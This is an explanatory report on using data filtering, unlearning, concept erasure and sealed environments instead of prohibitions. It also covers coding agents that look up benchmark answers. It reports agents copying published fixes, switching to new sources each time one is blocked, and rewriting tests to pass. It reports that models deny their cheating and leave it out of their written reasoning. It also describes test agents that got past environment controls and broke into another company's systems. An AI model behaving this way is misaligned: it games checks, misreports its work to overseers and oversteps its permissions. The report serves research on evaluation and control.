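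In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested whether distorting X-rays removes information about race and sex, using 194,359 images from 44,953 patients. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and added a fisheye effect. On the original images, a model trained to recognise race had an AUC of 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. On the distorted images, these figures fell to 0.83 and 0.71. Sex remained almost perfectly recognisable, with an AUC of 0.99 on both the original and distorted images.

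Models trained on distorted images to detect ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, performed about as well as models trained on ordinary images. The researchers also replaced the last layer of each model with one trained to predict race. Predictions were less accurate for the models trained on distorted images, so the distortion had reduced how much they encoded race. The effect on fairness is less certain. The difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.055 to 0.052, but the confidence interval for each figure ran from about 0.01 to 0.10.

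Sutariya and Petersen tried more selective changes. They blacked out everything outside the lungs (masking), cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, or evened out the image's local contrast. They trained a model on each version to detect diseases, then froze each model and trained a new final layer to predict race. The table gives the AUC for race and for diagnosis, on images from the same source as the training data and on images from a separate dataset.

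| Method | Race, same source | Race, other dataset | Diagnosis, same source | Diagnosis, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

On images from the same source, none of the changes made a real difference to race detection. On the other dataset, cropping reduced it a little and barely worsened diagnosis, while masking reduced it more but made diagnosis clearly worse. The comparison may understate the effect of such changes, because even the unchanged images went through small random rotations and flips during training. The race-detection figures are much lower than those of Wang and colleagues because these models were trained to detect disease, not race.

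Distortion requires no record of anyone's race, and a hospital can apply it to a finished model by averaging the predictions for several distorted copies of an image. But an AUC of 0.83 means the images still contain plenty of information about race. These methods make race harder for the model to use, which may weaken a shortcut the model didn't need. If race improves the score, the objective still rewards using whatever traces remain, so altering the inputs is not a substitute for prohibiting the use of race.

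### Filtering a language model's training text

Developers of language models can remove text on a forbidden subject before training. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering could keep such models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They tested the models with exam questions on related but less dangerous knowledge.

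Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 91% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest and selects which to remove. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

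They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions where they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not decline. The researchers had to revise the exam first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice questions, where random guessing scores 25%.

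Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, undoes most other safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good text on the subject to be a greater obstacle than the number of steps.

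In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of this resistance comes from missing information. One can often rewrite a network's internal numbers so that it gives exactly the same outputs but responds differently to further training. They tested this on two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. After brief further training, the filtered model reached 45% on new questions and the unfiltered one 60%. The rewritten filtered model reached 54%, and the rewritten unfiltered one only 43%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their test used only 293 training steps and three runs of each model, and the rewritten filtered model still scored below the original unfiltered one, so the test doesn't settle what happens over 10,000 steps. But it does show that slow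 relearning is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

A filter that works on whole documents misses forbidden passages in otherwise harmless ones. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on English documents that happened to contain scraps of French, and it picked up basic French. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. After token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text no better than a model trained on all the data with 1/7,000 of the computing. Filtering documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

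Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models others had trained on text without toxic content were not consistently harder to fine-tune to behave badly. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge.

Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt.

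Filtering can replace a prohibition during the original training, because the model's objective is to predict the text, and predicting the filtered text no longer rewards the forbidden knowledge. This lasts only until the objective changes, as it does when someone fine-tunes the model on the missing text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without data on viruses showed no measurable gap in later tests after training on the withheld data. Filtering also assumes that the remaining text does not contain the same information in another form.

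### Piecing together a missing fact

A filter can remove every statement of a fact but leave many clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could combine such clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about Paris that called it only "City 50337" and gave its distance and direction from other known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away.

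One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle. A second narrows this to at most two points, and a third is normally enough to tell which is correct. The researchers added noise to the distances, so the model had to combine many statements. It also learned about four other unknown cities at the same time, from 5,045 statements about each.

The models then answered questions unlike anything in their fine-tuning data, without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city the code name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time on average. They could also use the hidden fact to choose a typical food for the city, giving the correct one an average probability of 57% when the list included foods of neighbouring countries.

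Another experiment hid the bias of a coin. Models were trained only on single flips and had to determine whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers were seldom accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave the 80% answer a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers used this difference to identify which coin a model was trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

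Treutlein and colleagues described the ability as unreliable, especially for complicated facts, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct dangerous knowledge this way. The special datasets made the task easier because every statement in them was relevant. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, so their judgement about the 2024 models is a poor guide to much stronger ones.

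A language model may reconstruct a fact removed from its training data by combining hints from the remaining documents, just as a model can combine two poor copies of a forbidden cue that are each useless alone. Training rewards this if the missing fact helps the model predict the remaining text. A developer who filters documents one at a time will miss these hints, because no single document reveals the fact.

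### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text written by another. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that the second model, called the student, can pick up a trait of the first, called the teacher, from text that has nothing to do with it. The experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
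2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often says "owl".

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student chose cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they used the smallest possible low-rank adapter. A low-rank adapter is a small addition to the model that can change its parameters in only a few directions, and developers use it because it reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning.

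A calculation for the simplest case, based on an argument by Cloud and colleagues, shows how numbers can carry a preference. Let the student start with parameters θ and let the teacher have parameters θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

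Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change, or at least not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different parameters, the overlap could be negative.

Experiments mostly support this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count the letters in words wrote answers to ordinary instructions. After training on those answers, a student from the same original model improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a similar student with an untrained teacher.

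A different starting point weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small models that differed in their initial parameters, their training data or both. They looked at students that preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did. In one family of models, the typical gain for these students was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, but only 0.8 points when their initial parameters and the order of their training data both differed.

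Researchers have found other conditions in which the effect fades or disappears:

- **A different system prompt.** This is the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without one. The original model did so in 9%.
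- **A complicated trait.** *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the method failed to pass on a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Even simple preferences passed to the student in only one of the four models tested.
- **Changes to the text.** According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues found exceptions. They replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and some small models still showed 40% to 92% of the effect.

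Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artefact of low-rank adapters. Feng and colleagues show that this result depended partly on settings and data. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when there were enough lists, although it needed far more of them than a small adapter did. Penalties on large parameter changes strengthened the effect, as they strengthened shortcuts in Bombari and Mondelli's work. A developer who fine-tunes cautiously to limit side effects may therefore make this one worse.

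Preferences can also survive in ordinary prose. In related experiments, researchers removed every explicit reference to the preference from answers to everyday instructions, and none of the data defences they tried reliably detected or removed what was left. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, could still identify the subject of the preference to some extent by comparing the text with clean answers. They scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the text and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

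Filtering data by content therefore can't enforce a ban on a trait of this kind. The forbidden content is already absent, and the student model acquires the trait by accurately imitating the teacher. Knowing which model wrote the data, and avoiding a teacher closely related to the student, protects better than reading the data.

### Machine unlearning

Sometimes a developer learns only after training that certain data should not have been used. Machine unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on that data. Training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different models from the same data. Unlearning is exact if the model it produces has the same probability distribution as a model trained by the original procedure on only the remaining data.

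The obvious way to completely remove the influence of some data is to retrain the model without it. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model that was trained on it. Splitting the data is rarely practical for a large language model, because a single model needs to train on all of it.

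Approximate unlearning only has to come close. One common definition requires that, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(U ∈ S) / P(A(D∖F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε.

With ε = 0 this is exact unlearning, and with ε = 0.1 an outcome can become at most about 11% more likely. Most unlearning methods for language models have no such bound. Their developers show that the model answers questions about the targeted subject poorly, but this doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

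In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this by measuring how much fine-tuning was needed to restore the knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus and trained models on the rest. They then applied RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of a subject towards a random one, to one filtered model. They applied suppression to another during training, following every 50 ordinary steps with one that increased the model's error on some of the removed medical documents. The table shows, for models with about a billion parameters, how much worse each was at medical questions than a model trained on everything, and how many tokens of medical articles it then needed to train on to predict such articles as well as that model.

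| Method | Extra error on medical questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before fine-tuning, the model with RMU seemed to retain the least of the targeted information. During fine-tuning, however, it acquired that information almost as fast as the model trained with filtering alone, and about 14 times faster than the model with suppression during training. Testing the models only with questions, without fine-tuning them, would have ranked the methods wrongly.

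O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether knowledge was suppressed or absent. They fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles instead of text about the forbidden subject. Models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their knowledge of the subject, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles could not have supplied the recovered knowledge, so it must already have been in the parameters.

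Relearning speed is harder to interpret, because a model can relearn quickly even if its outputs contain no trace of the information. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a construction. In its simplest case, the model's output is wφ, where the feature φ always equals the right answer y, which is either +1 or −1. If unlearning sets w to 0, the feature remains, but the output is always 0 and contains no information about y. A single training step of size 1 on the squared error ½(wφ − y)² then moves w from 0 to 1, which makes every answer right again.

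The comparison in *DETER* also bears on whether removing data is enough. Filtering only leaves medical text out of training, whereas suppression in effect penalises the model for predicting such text well. Adding this penalty multiplied the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge by about 20, with almost no loss on general text, although knowledge of biology suffered somewhat. Recovery was still possible, and the 2.09 million tokens it took are only about 0.01% of what the model saw in its original training. The token counts in *DETER* are much smaller than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because predicting medical prose as well as before is easier than learning the answers to specialised questions.

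Exact unlearning can replace a rule against using particular records, though the model may still have learned the same facts from other records. The approximate methods tested here can't replace such a rule, at least when someone else can train the model further.

### Concept erasure

Concept erasure edits the numbers a model uses to represent each input so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from them. The best-known method, LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023), guarantees that the edited numbers have zero covariance with the attribute. For an attribute with two values, such as sex in most datasets, this means both groups have the same average representation. A linear classifier trained to predict the attribute from the edited numbers, using a standard loss such as cross-entropy, then does best by ignoring them.

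If x is the original representation, the edited one is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ),

where μ is the average representation and Σ records how its parts vary together. Reading from the right, the formula centres x and rescales it so that it varies equally in every direction. P then picks out the one direction in which the groups' averages differ, and the last factor undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the difference. Of all the edits of this form that achieve the guarantee, LEACE changes the representation least on average. The designer needs to know people's attributes to work out the formula, but not to apply it to new cases.

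The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the example of the company where site and shift together reveal everyone's sex, men and women have the same averages on both columns, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear classifier would predict sex as well as before. Most layers of a neural network are followed by nonlinear layers, which could do the same.

Even a linear reading can reveal more than the guarantee suggests. Belrose and colleagues also derived a version of LEACE for cases where the designer knows each person's attribute. Suppose one number in a hiring model is 1 for applicants with a driving licence and 0 for the others. Half the applicants are men, and 80% of men but only 20% of women have a licence. This version subtracts 0.3 from every man's number and adds 0.3 to every woman's:

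| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| No licence | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is now 0.5 for both sexes. But a cut-off at 0.5 still separates people with a licence from people without one, so it predicts sex correctly 80% of the time, just as the licence did before the edit. The edit also means that anyone who knows whether an applicant has a licence can now work out the applicant's sex from the number with certainty.

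*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies leaks of this second kind, where an attribute can still be predicted among people who share the same outcome. It proposes applying the equal-averages condition within each outcome group instead of to everyone at once. Other methods aim to make the representation fully independent of the attribute, which would also stop nonlinear classifiers from predicting it but is a much stronger requirement than equal averages.

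If only a linear layer follows the edited representation, its average output is the same for both groups whatever the training objective, so erasure has the same effect as a constraint on the difference between those averages. This doesn't hold when nonlinear layers follow, because with further training they could learn to use whatever group information remains.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares an edit of this general kind with telling a model not to discriminate. The researchers asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier work had suggested that an instruction to ignore race and gender was enough to prevent bias, but it failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview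 rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black over White applicants and of women over men. The models could infer these attributes from clues such as the college an applicant had attended, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

The researchers then used a simple artificial dataset to find the directions in the models' internal representations that corresponded to race and gender, and set each applicant's position along them to a neutral value. This reduced the differences to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all of them, with little loss of general ability. Because the researchers measured decisions, the result shows what the models used, not only what they encoded. The edit worked better than a written prohibition, but the models were never trained with it in place. If a company fine-tuned an edited model to match its past hiring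 decisions, and race helped to predict them, the training objective would reward the use of any trace of race that the edit had missed.

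## Keeping agents from looking up answers

Filtering a model's training data does not stop an agent from looking up the removed information while it works. Many tests of coding agents make this possible because they use bugs whose fixes are already public.

### Tests built from repaired bugs

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI stopped using, come from 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. SWE-bench Pro has the same design but harder problems, 731 of them public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

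The agent may still be able to find the original repair. Programmers keep such projects in version-control systems, which record every change. Returning the files to their state before the repair leaves the later changes in that record, so an agent can receive the repair along with the bug. The test computer may also hold a second copy of the code. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes models recovering missing functions from other copies of the same project. The repair is usually also on the project's public website, and a model may remember it from its training data.

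CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the American standards agency NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test problem with information that the examiner did not intend it to have and that it would not have in real work. For example, a programmer facing a new bug has no existing fix to copy. Unlike contamination of training data, this can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

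An agent may also infer from its environment that a fix exists. In one run that Jain describes, the agent had to fix a bug in the program jq that users had reported in 2019. The test computer had a later, fixed version of jq installed, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that somebody had already fixed it and began searching for the fix.

### How often agents retrieve the answer

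Agents rarely succeeded by looking up answers in the tests that CAISI reviewed in late 2025. CAISI found that at least 0.1% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified succeeded because the agent read a later version of the code. Only OpenAI's o3 did this, on 2 of 498 problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the agent found a published solution. Failed attempts to solve problems in unintended ways were much more common.

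In 2026, Jain found far more retrieval. An AI auditor reviewed 731 runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, attempted SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent had passed. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% of all runs it found the fix in the project's history.

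The company then repeated the test in a sealed environment, which excludes known sources of the answers and restricts network access. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the model had needed the published repair every time it retrieved one, its score would have fallen to about 32%. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, it could apparently have produced a working repair without looking it up, though it may have remembered some of them. The estimate is rough because a sealed environment also cuts off legitimate help, such as documentation.

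An examiner has to distinguish these two figures because the 63% measures how often the agent used forbidden data, while the 14.1-point fall measures how much its score depended on having access to it.

Cursor also tested several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark. The table gives each model's result at the highest effort setting Cursor tested.

| Model | Score in the ordinary environment | Points lost in the sealed environment |
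|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 0.3 |

The loss grew with each new version of Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, too, the oldest of the three versions lost less than one point. The GPT models did not follow this pattern and generally lost less than the newest Opus model. Losses also tended to be larger at higher effort settings. Opus 4.8 lost about 4 to 5 points at its three lowest settings and 8 to 9 at its two highest.

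Sealing the environment can change how models rank. Among 18 combinations of model and effort level, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the ordinary environment and last in the sealed one.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool, develops Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models, and recommends tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the most of any model, and a company looking for flattering results would be unlikely to publish that. The numbers also depend on the setup, which is a more serious reason for caution. Cursor's copies of the problems predated a correction that removed later history from SWE-bench. Jain also notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

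### How training encourages retrieval

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and behaviour that led to a high reward becomes more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the repaired program passes its tests, the agent receives the same reward for copying a repair as for writing one, so training strengthens the habit of looking for existing repairs.

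Poolside, which develops coding models, caught its model Laguna M.1 looking up answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run in which the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Staff were suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks had not risen similarly. They found that the test files still contained the projects' later history, and that the model was copying fixes from it.

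With the history removed, the agent looked for the projects on the website that hosts them. When Poolside blocked that site, the agent tried web archives and other places that store code. Many of these attempts failed, but each restriction only led the agent to try another source, as in the argument about unblocked strategies.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the same behavior in another model. Before training, the team removed links and labels that could lead an agent to later versions of a project. Late in reinforcement learning, agents still began trying to retrieve the fixes over the network, and they found new ways to do so as they became more capable. *Maco-RL* reports that agents retrieved fixes in both training and tests, and that its developers then removed the leaks they had found.

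In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model searched for the answer at some point, even though there was none to find. Gui gave nine models 20 problems from three large software projects, with three attempts at each. The agents had no network access, the projects contained no later history, and the problems came from a private collection. The searches typically began in the project's history and widened to the rest of the computer when that failed.

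The models searched mostly on the hardest problems. None searched on two of the simplest, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label for an image format. This fits the earlier calculation, in which searching was worthwhile only for a difficult bug. But no search could succeed in this environment, so an optimal agent that knew this would not have tried. Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where the answer was available. He did not observe their training, but the accounts from Poolside and the Qwen Team make his inference plausible. A developer who seals the final test but leaves the training environment open will probably be testing an agent that has already learned to search.

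Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Its only recorded suspicious action was inspecting the installed software while working on a build failure, which is a normal step for that kind of problem. Gui takes this as evidence that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's audit of the same model makes that hard to accept. The two results may be compatible if Opus 4.8 readily uses public answers when it has web access but does not search a closed system for them. The studies also used different problems and prompts, and the agents in Gui's study could only read the code and propose a repair.

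### Sealing the environment

The most direct remedy is to remove the answer. Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of the bug report and gives the agent no network access. Cursor replaces the history with a single starting entry and allows connections only to approved sources of software packages. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, where agents had legitimately consulted documentation, it allows package installation and access to approved websites.

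Some tests need network access. Adams and colleagues point out that some problems require the agent to download material, and that the software running the test may need the same website that holds the answers. The Qwen Team likewise considered it unreasonable to cut off the network during training, so it added a rule that blocks attempts to reach the project's online repository and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively stopped agents from looking up answers. With the rule in place, the average run grew from 50 to 130 turns over the course of training, which the team describes as a new ability to work on long tasks.

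The Qwen Team's method affects what the agent learns as well as what it can reach. A blocked attempt produces no answer and earns no reward, so training should not reinforce it, even without an added term in the objective. However, the rule recognises only certain kinds of request, and the report does not count attempts that took another form. Poolside's experience suggests that agents with a network connection will find other sources.

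A sealed environment blocks only the routes to answers that its builder thought of. CAIS removed the history and blocked the main website from its version of SWE-bench Pro, but warns that more powerful models may find routes it did not foresee. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark got past the controls on their environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that attempts to look up solutions were "a primary driver" of the incident.

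Sealing also can't remove what a model has memorized. A benchmark of newly written problems avoids this, because no published repair exists to memorize or look up.

### Stating the prohibition in the prompt

An examiner can also tell the agent not to look up answers. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) provides the best comparison of this remedy with sealing. The researchers tested three open-weight models on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Multilingual. They removed later history from every project, then varied whether the agent had network access and whether its prompt contained a rule on originality.

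The rule required the agent to base its solution only on the current state of the project. It prohibited looking at the public version of the project, later changes or hidden tests, and reproducing the published code from memory. It also stated that a solution obtained in any of these ways would not count. The same three models also judged each run by majority vote. The table gives the range across the three models as agents.

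| Condition | Runs with an attempt | Problems solved | Runs solved with the help of retrieved or remembered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no rule | 61–90% | 81–90% | 36–72% |
| No network, no rule | 59–91% | 71–77% | 15–26% |
| Network and rule | 10–14% | 73–77% | 3–6% |
| No network, with rule | 9–14% | 73–79% | 3–7% |

Cutting off the network prevented the agents from downloading anything but barely changed how often they tried to get the answers. They relied more on memory. The judges found that agents had successfully used remembered code in 13% to 21% of runs with the network and 23% to 34% without it. The rule reduced attempts of every kind and, even with the network open, lowered scores to roughly the level of the sealed environment.

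The rule probably worked less well than the table suggests. Two of the researchers checked the judges' verdicts on one model, using 100 problems under each condition. With the network open and the rule in place, they found attempts in 33 runs, while the judges found them in 21. They also thought 33 runs had used outside information successfully, compared with the judges' 10. The sample favoured problems on which the model's results differed between conditions, so these figures don't apply to the whole benchmark. Without the rule, the researchers found attempts in 91 of the 100 runs, so the reduction was still large.

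Recall from memory is especially hard to judge, because a judge can detect it only if the model writes that it is recalling the published code. An agent told not to recall anything may still do so without mentioning it.

Ludwig and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original problems. Without the rule, the agents tried to find outside solutions in 56% to 89% of runs, but solved the problem with such help in at most 8% of runs. The rule reduced attempts to between 1% and 10% of runs. Because there was little to retrieve, scores changed only slightly, with some rising and others falling.

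Other experiments show that the effect of an instruction varies greatly with the model and the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied agents that exploit the tests rather than retrieve answers. They altered programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification. An agent could pass only by breaking the rules, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognises them.

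On short problems, a loosely worded prompt led GPT-5 to cheat 92% of the time. A strict prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, reduced this to 1%. The same strict prompt reduced o3's cheating rate from more than 85% to 33%. On larger problems from SWE-bench, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting the agent end the task by reporting that it needed human attention worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger problems fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests was more reliable than an instruction. It reduced successful cheating by every model to nearly zero, but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable problems.

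The wording of an instruction can matter in ways that are hard to explain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 often cheated on a task in which it had to speed up the training of a model. A participant in a one-week project programme at BlueDot Impact repeated the task and found cheating in all 10 runs. Telling the agent explicitly to train a model and not copy the reference model made no difference. Adding one line that threatened disqualification reduced cheating to 3 runs in 10. With so few runs, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result suggests that o3 was not just misunderstanding the task. The rule that worked well for Ludwig and colleagues also contained a threat, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the threat.

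Poolside tried a short instruction telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. On a version of its model that was particularly prone to looking up answers, the instruction measurably reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Adams and colleagues note that the result depends on how well the agent follows instructions in general. CAISI, a centre at NIST, also recommends clear rules but does not report how much they reduce cheating. It did find that better rules led its reviewing models to raise fewer false alarms.

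A rule in the prompt against looking up answers doesn't change the training objective. If training rewards every passing solution, an agent that ignores the rule earns more reward than one that obeys it, and with enough training the rule may lose its effect. To prevent this, the developer has to check whether the agent obeyed the rule and make the reward depend on the result of that check.

### Judges, penalties and transcripts

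A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. Reading transcripts by hand takes too long for large tests, so examiners increasingly use language models, called judges, to search them for violations. CAISI recommends automatically failing any run in which a judge finds a violation, at least where violations are common. Poolside is building judges for the same purpose and wants to penalize retrieval during training.

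The detection rate the judge needs depends on how much retrieval improves the chance of passing. Suppose a run earns 1 if it passes and nothing if the judge detects retrieval. On a hard bug, where a search raises the chance of passing from 40% to 99%, retrieval increases the expected reward unless the judge catches about 60% of cases. At that rate, the expected reward with retrieval is 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40, the same as without it. On an easy bug, where the chance rises from 95% to 99%, catching about 4% is enough. A weaker judge could suffice if the penalty for detected retrieval were larger than the loss of the reward. The penalty must exceed the gain from retrieval divided by the detection rate.

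Measured detection rates are close to the level needed for hard bugs, and sometimes below it. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger ones. In Ludwig and colleagues' check, the judges caught 20 of the 33 runs in which the researchers saw an attempt despite the rule. Neither group trained an agent against its judges. Adams and colleagues call their judges highly effective at flagging known kinds of retrieval, but they give no figures and do not report how a penalty affected the model. So far, the case for penalties is therefore mainly theoretical.

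Several practices make judges more accurate. CAISI gives them examples of what does and does not count as a violation, along with the intended solution so that they can recognise an unintended one. It also combines the verdicts of several models. While developing the system, CAISI started with judges that flagged too much, so that they would be less likely to miss a whole type of behaviour, and narrowed their instructions after people had checked the results.

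Judges mostly find the violations that their designers already know about. Poolside therefore has people and models continually read samples of transcripts for anything unusual, and it records the agents' network requests to make this easier. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders do the same. After users discovered that SWE-bench projects contained their own later history, they could check the published runs to see which results this had affected.

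Asking an agent whether it cheated cannot replace reading the record of what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers cybersecurity tests in which agents had to find a hidden string without leaving the permitted part of a simulated network. According to The Decoder, all five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When the researchers asked about these attempts afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time.

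Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often omitted the prohibited action, and in some runs the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A judge that reads only the reasoning will therefore miss cases that are visible in the agent's actions. AISI also checks transcripts by hand before publishing results, but expects such methods to become less effective as models improve.

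### When looking things up is part of the work

Good programmers consult documentation, study similar programs and reuse published solutions. If a bug in a company's software already has a public fix, finding and adapting it is usually right. An agent that never looked up solutions would be less useful, so a ban that makes sense in a test can be a mistake in ordinary use.

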